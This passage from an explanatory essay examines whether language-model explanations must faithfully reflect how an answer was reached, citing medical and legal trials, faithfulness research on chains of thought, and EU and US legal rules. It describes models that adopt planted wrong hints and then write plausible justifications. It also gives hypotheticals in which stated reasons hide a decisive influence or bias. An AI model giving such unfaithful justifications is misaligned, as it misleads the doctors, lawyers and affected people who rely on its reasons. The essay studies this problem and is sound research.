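The students came from science and engineering courses, not from law or medicine. A specialist might catch more errors by checking an explanation against years of experience, but may also be confident enough to skip it. In the puzzle experiment, students who were more confident at first were less likely to adopt a conflicting answer from the model. This helps people whose first answer is right but makes the others less likely to correct their mistakes.

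### Warning the reader

Another approach is to tell readers when to be suspicious. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 AI-trained physicians into two groups. Both worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also received a nudge, which combined a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark with a red, amber or green rating of each recommendation. The ratings were based on the average of scores from three other language models.

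The physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be slight or substantial. Because they received the reminder and the light together, the trial does not show which of the two raised their scores. The overall score also combines cases with and without errors, so it does not show whether the physicians became too suspicious of good recommendations.

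The light prompts a doctor to look again at a diagnosis but gives no medical reason to doubt it. It may have worked because the warning came from different models. In the LSAT experiment, ChatGPT's own probabilities did not improve accuracy, and ChatGPT often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers.

The lights may have looked more reliable than they would be in a clinic because the researchers planted the errors, and three independent models would probably detect many of them. When a model makes a mistake of its own, other models trained on similar text may make the same one and turn the light green. A doctor might then be less likely to check the answer than if there were no light.

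Chanda and colleagues propose warnings tied more closely to the evidence. An assistant could flag a weak search, state whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same subject, and require the doctor to explicitly check before changing an answer. They have not yet tested these designs.

### The missing trial with lawyers

No published trial appears to isolate the effect of a language model's explanations on practising lawyers' decisions. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which examines the evidence for relying on legal AI, covers tests of invented content, errors in commercial research tools and the checking of citations. It also covers a study in which law professors compared AI answers with other professors' answers and generally preferred the AI's. The study measured the professors' preferences but did not test whether they noticed wrong answers.

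The nearest evidence about lawyers is opinion. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, the Polish examiners who marked the models' judgments worried that their "deceptive fluency" could lead inexperienced practitioners to accept flawed arguments. The examiners were well placed to spot the flaws because they were experts marking an exam and expected mistakes, but nobody has measured how many of the same flaws a junior solicitor with a deadline would miss.

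A trial could use disputes like the one over the bakery's oven. Solicitors would first decide whether each claim was in time. They would then see a model's conclusion, randomly assigned to appear alone, with reasons, or with reasons and a citation. Some conclusions would be wrong, and some of those would cite a real section that does not support them. Chanda and colleagues recommend a similar design for medicine, in which researchers vary the correctness of the answer and the quality of the evidence separately. Recording whether the solicitors opened the statute would also show whether a citation makes them more or less likely to check the law.

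## Whether a sound justification is enough

A solicitor who reads a model's explanation of the oven dispute can look up the Limitation Act and check the dates. If every step holds, she may not care whether those steps produced the answer. Barez and colleagues report that some researchers think, more generally, that explanations need not be faithful. In their example, a model gets a diagnosis right by copying the answer from similar cases in its training data, then explains it with textbook medicine. The explanation misdescribes what the model did, but it still helps a doctor verify the diagnosis.

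Judges and doctors often reach a view first and find reasons for it afterwards, and others seem to judge those reasons on their merits. If readers can judge a model's reasons in the same way, a sound explanation is enough. They can do so when they can check everything the conclusion depends on, but for many medical and legal judgments they can't.

### Discovery and justification

Silveira (2014), in *Discovery and Justification of Judicial Decisions*, defines discovery as the process by which a judge actually reaches a decision, and justification as the judge's public defence of it. The distinction became prominent in legal theory through a dispute about how judges think. Formalists held that judges deduce decisions from rules, and the American legal realists disagreed. The judge Joseph Hutcheson reported that he brooded over a case until a hunch came, then searched the rules and precedents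 for some that would justify it. The lawyer Jerome Frank thought that judges work out most judgments backwards like this.

Wasserstrom (1961), in *The Judicial Decision*, argued that the realists were studying discovery, while the formalists were studying justification. He imagined a scientist who writes 1,000 chemical combinations on slips of paper, draws one from a hat and announces that it is a vaccine against cancer. This is a ridiculous way to choose a vaccine, but tests can still show whether the vaccine works.

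Later philosophers disagreed about how much discovery matters. According to Silveira, Joseph Raz held that people need only do what a reason requires, even if by chance. By that standard, it makes no difference whether the model in the oven case applied the six-year rule or followed the user's remark. Ronald Dworkin thought that in very hard cases we should ask whether the judge decided responsibly, which is partly a question about discovery.

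### What the comparison with judges leaves out

The realists' account of judging supports the argument less than it seems to. Frank added that a judge who cannot find acceptable premises for a hunch will normally drop it and look for another conclusion, so reasons found after the hunch can still change the decision. Zenon Bankowski made a related objection to Wasserstrom, that testing an idea is part of discovering it, so the scientist with the hat has not discovered a vaccine until the tests succeed.

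Requiring a model to give reasons may not prevent errors. When Afolabi and colleagues gave commercial models a wrong hint, the models usually adopted it and wrote medical reasons for it. Judges may fail in the same way. The realists relied largely on judges' own reports, which are no more certain to be accurate than a model's.

Sound reasons are also not always enough for a judge's decision to stand. In *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords set aside Lord Chancellor Cottenham's decision because he owned shares in the canal company that had won. Nobody suggested that the shares had influenced him, and the Lords reached the same result on the merits. Courts can usually take a judge's written reasons at face value partly because rules like this one deal separately with what might have influenced the judge. A language model has no financial interests to disclose, and its users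 often don't know what influenced it.

### An answer the reader can check and one she cannot

Suppose the model in the oven case followed the remark that the claim was "surely too late" but wrote the correct analysis. The solicitor reads section 5, confirms the dates of the breach and the claim, and asks her client whether the seller hid the fault. She now has her own grounds for the conclusion and no longer depends on the model's. Similarly, anyone who can check each line of a mathematical proof can accept the theorem without knowing how its author thought of it.

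Even here she has to look beyond the explanation, because a model justifying an answer it has already reached might leave out evidence of concealment while every step it writes is true. A sound justification is enough for her because she knows what else could change the result.

Suppose an 82-year-old man is in hospital with severe pneumonia, and his doctor has to advise the family about intensive care. A model estimates that he has a 15% chance of surviving it, and cites his age, failing kidneys and weak heart. All three facts are true and lower his chances, but they would fit an estimate of 30% just as well. The estimate depends on how much weight the model gives each fact, and the doctor cannot reproduce that weighting from the explanation.

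Suppose also that the model's estimate is low mainly because of an old note in his file, which calls him "a poor candidate for intensive care". A colleague wrote it during a different illness, from which the patient recovered. The explanation does not mention the note. If it did, the doctor would see that the estimate was too pessimistic. Without knowing about the note, she will also expect the estimate to rise if his kidneys recover, but the note may keep it low.

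One could object that this explanation was never sound, since three facts do not establish a figure of 15%. But no short list of facts would establish it, and doctors still have to make such estimates. A better reply is that the hospital can check the model's record. If about 150 of every 1,000 patients with an estimate of 15% survive, the doctor has a good reason, independent of the explanation, to trust the figure. The estimates could still be systematically too low for a smaller group, such as patients with outdated notes, and an average over all patients would not show this.

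Findings about a witness's credibility raise the same difficulty. A model might recommend disbelieving a witness because she hesitated and confused two dates. A reader of the transcript can confirm both facts but not how much they should count. If the model actually judged her less credible because of her imperfect English, the stated reasons would conceal a bias. Barez and colleagues warn that plausible reasoning in law can mask biases that a model learned from its training data.

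### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought does not, by itself, explain a model's answer. They require the reasoning to be correct and the conclusion to depend on the stated reasons, so a step is irrelevant if replacing it with its opposite would not change the answer. The explanation must also disclose all the relevant causes of the answer. It need not match the model's internal calculations one to one, as long as it gives enough insight into them for the task.

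They doubt that chains of thought reliably meet these conditions, partly because of how language models work. A model can follow several routes to an answer in parallel, for example when finding the square root of 144, but a text presents steps in sequence and usually describes only one route. They also cite experiments in which adding meaningless filler, such as dots, enabled models to solve problems they had previously failed. Some of the benefit of writing out steps may therefore come from the extra computation rather than from their content.

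The argument from parallel calculation is suggestive but not conclusive. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence comes mostly from smaller models. Any short account of a complicated process, such as a doctor's account of a diagnosis, also leaves things out, and we still call some of these accounts explanations.

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that tests with planted hints confuse unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. A chain of thought has to compress a model's many calculations into a short account, so it may omit a hint and still report other influences accurately. In their experiments on questions that require several linked steps, many chains of thought that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures, more than half of them in some models. When the models could use more computation per question, they mentioned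 the hint far more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

This is a good reply to anyone who treats a chain of thought as worthless because it left out a hint, but it is weaker support for the view that faithfulness is unnecessary. In the intensive care case, the doctor needs to know about the old note, and calling the explanation incomplete instead of unfaithful does not help her. An omission is more serious if knowing about the missing influence would change the reader's decision. The results with larger budgets are more useful in practice because they suggest that developers could get models to disclose more.

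Barez and colleagues want people to keep using chains of thought to communicate, but to verify them by other means before relying on them as accounts of how a model reached its answer.

### The EU ruling on automated credit scores

The law sometimes determines which kind of reason a person is owed. The clearest requirement for a faithful one comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her information suggesting that her credit was very good, although the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

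CK relied on Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court held that this means explaining the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. Its purpose is to let people understand the decision well enough to contest it. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

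A generated justification could not satisfy this duty just by being sound. Even a good argument that CK was a poor credit risk would fail if the system had rejected her for some other reason. A chain of thought might satisfy the duty if someone had verified that it described the real procedure, but a very long one could fail because it was too hard to understand. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests another approach, which is to tell people to what extent different data would have changed the result. A company using a language model could find this out by running perturbation tests on the applicant's details.

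The right is limited to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It would generally not cover a diagnosis that a doctor makes herself after considering a model's suggestion.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions that people make with the help of an AI system. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right.

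Annex III includes systems that help judges research and apply the law, but not a law firm's research assistant. It also includes systems for emergency triage. Most diagnostic software is high-risk under a different part of the Act, which covers regulated products such as medical devices, so Article 86 does not apply to it.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. A week earlier, the EU published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, whose text on EUR-Lex postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. The postponement does not cover Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, among the remedies, as the European Commission's *Article 86* page shows. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* points out. An organisation could therefore argue that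 no system is legally high-risk yet and that nobody can use the right until December 2027.

Under the amended Article 111, systems already on the market by then will generally have to comply with the Act only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

A model's explanation could supply part of what Article 86 of the EU AI Act requires. If a tribunal adopted a sound analysis as its own, that analysis could state the main elements of the decision. But the tribunal would have to explain the system's role itself, because the model has no information about whether the tribunal studied its draft or simply signed it.

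The article does not settle whether the tribunal must also disclose what influenced the model. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. On that reading, a justification that hid a decisive influence would not be enough.

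### The American rule on reviewable advice

Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the software is intended to let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she does not rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, however well it explains its recommendations, and neither does software that advises patients directly.

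The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. The revised guidance recommends that developers describe the software's logic or methods in plain language, along with the data behind it and the results of clinical validation. The software should also show the patient information it used and point out relevant gaps, such as missing results. The guidance is not binding, but it indicates how the agency will interpret the statute.

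A generated justification could meet part of this condition. Suppose software recommends a scan for the woman who became breathless after her hip operation, and cites her surgery, her swollen calf and a current guideline. A doctor can check all three and decide for herself, however the software reached its recommendation. If Congress mainly wanted to prevent reliance on the software, this may be enough. On a more literal reading, "the basis" means what the recommendation was actually based on, and an invented rationale would not qualify. In either case, the developer would have to supply the validation results and the description of the methods, because a model's explanation of one patient's case cannot provide them.

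The estimate of the old man's chances in intensive care would probably fail the statute's condition on both readings. The doctor can confirm his age, kidney function and heart disease, but she cannot calculate the 15% figure from them, so she would have to rely on the software for it. Even when a doctor could review the basis, she may not do it well, as the dermatology study of cited sources showed. The condition concerns what the software is intended to make possible, so a product could meet it even if many doctors never opened the guideline.
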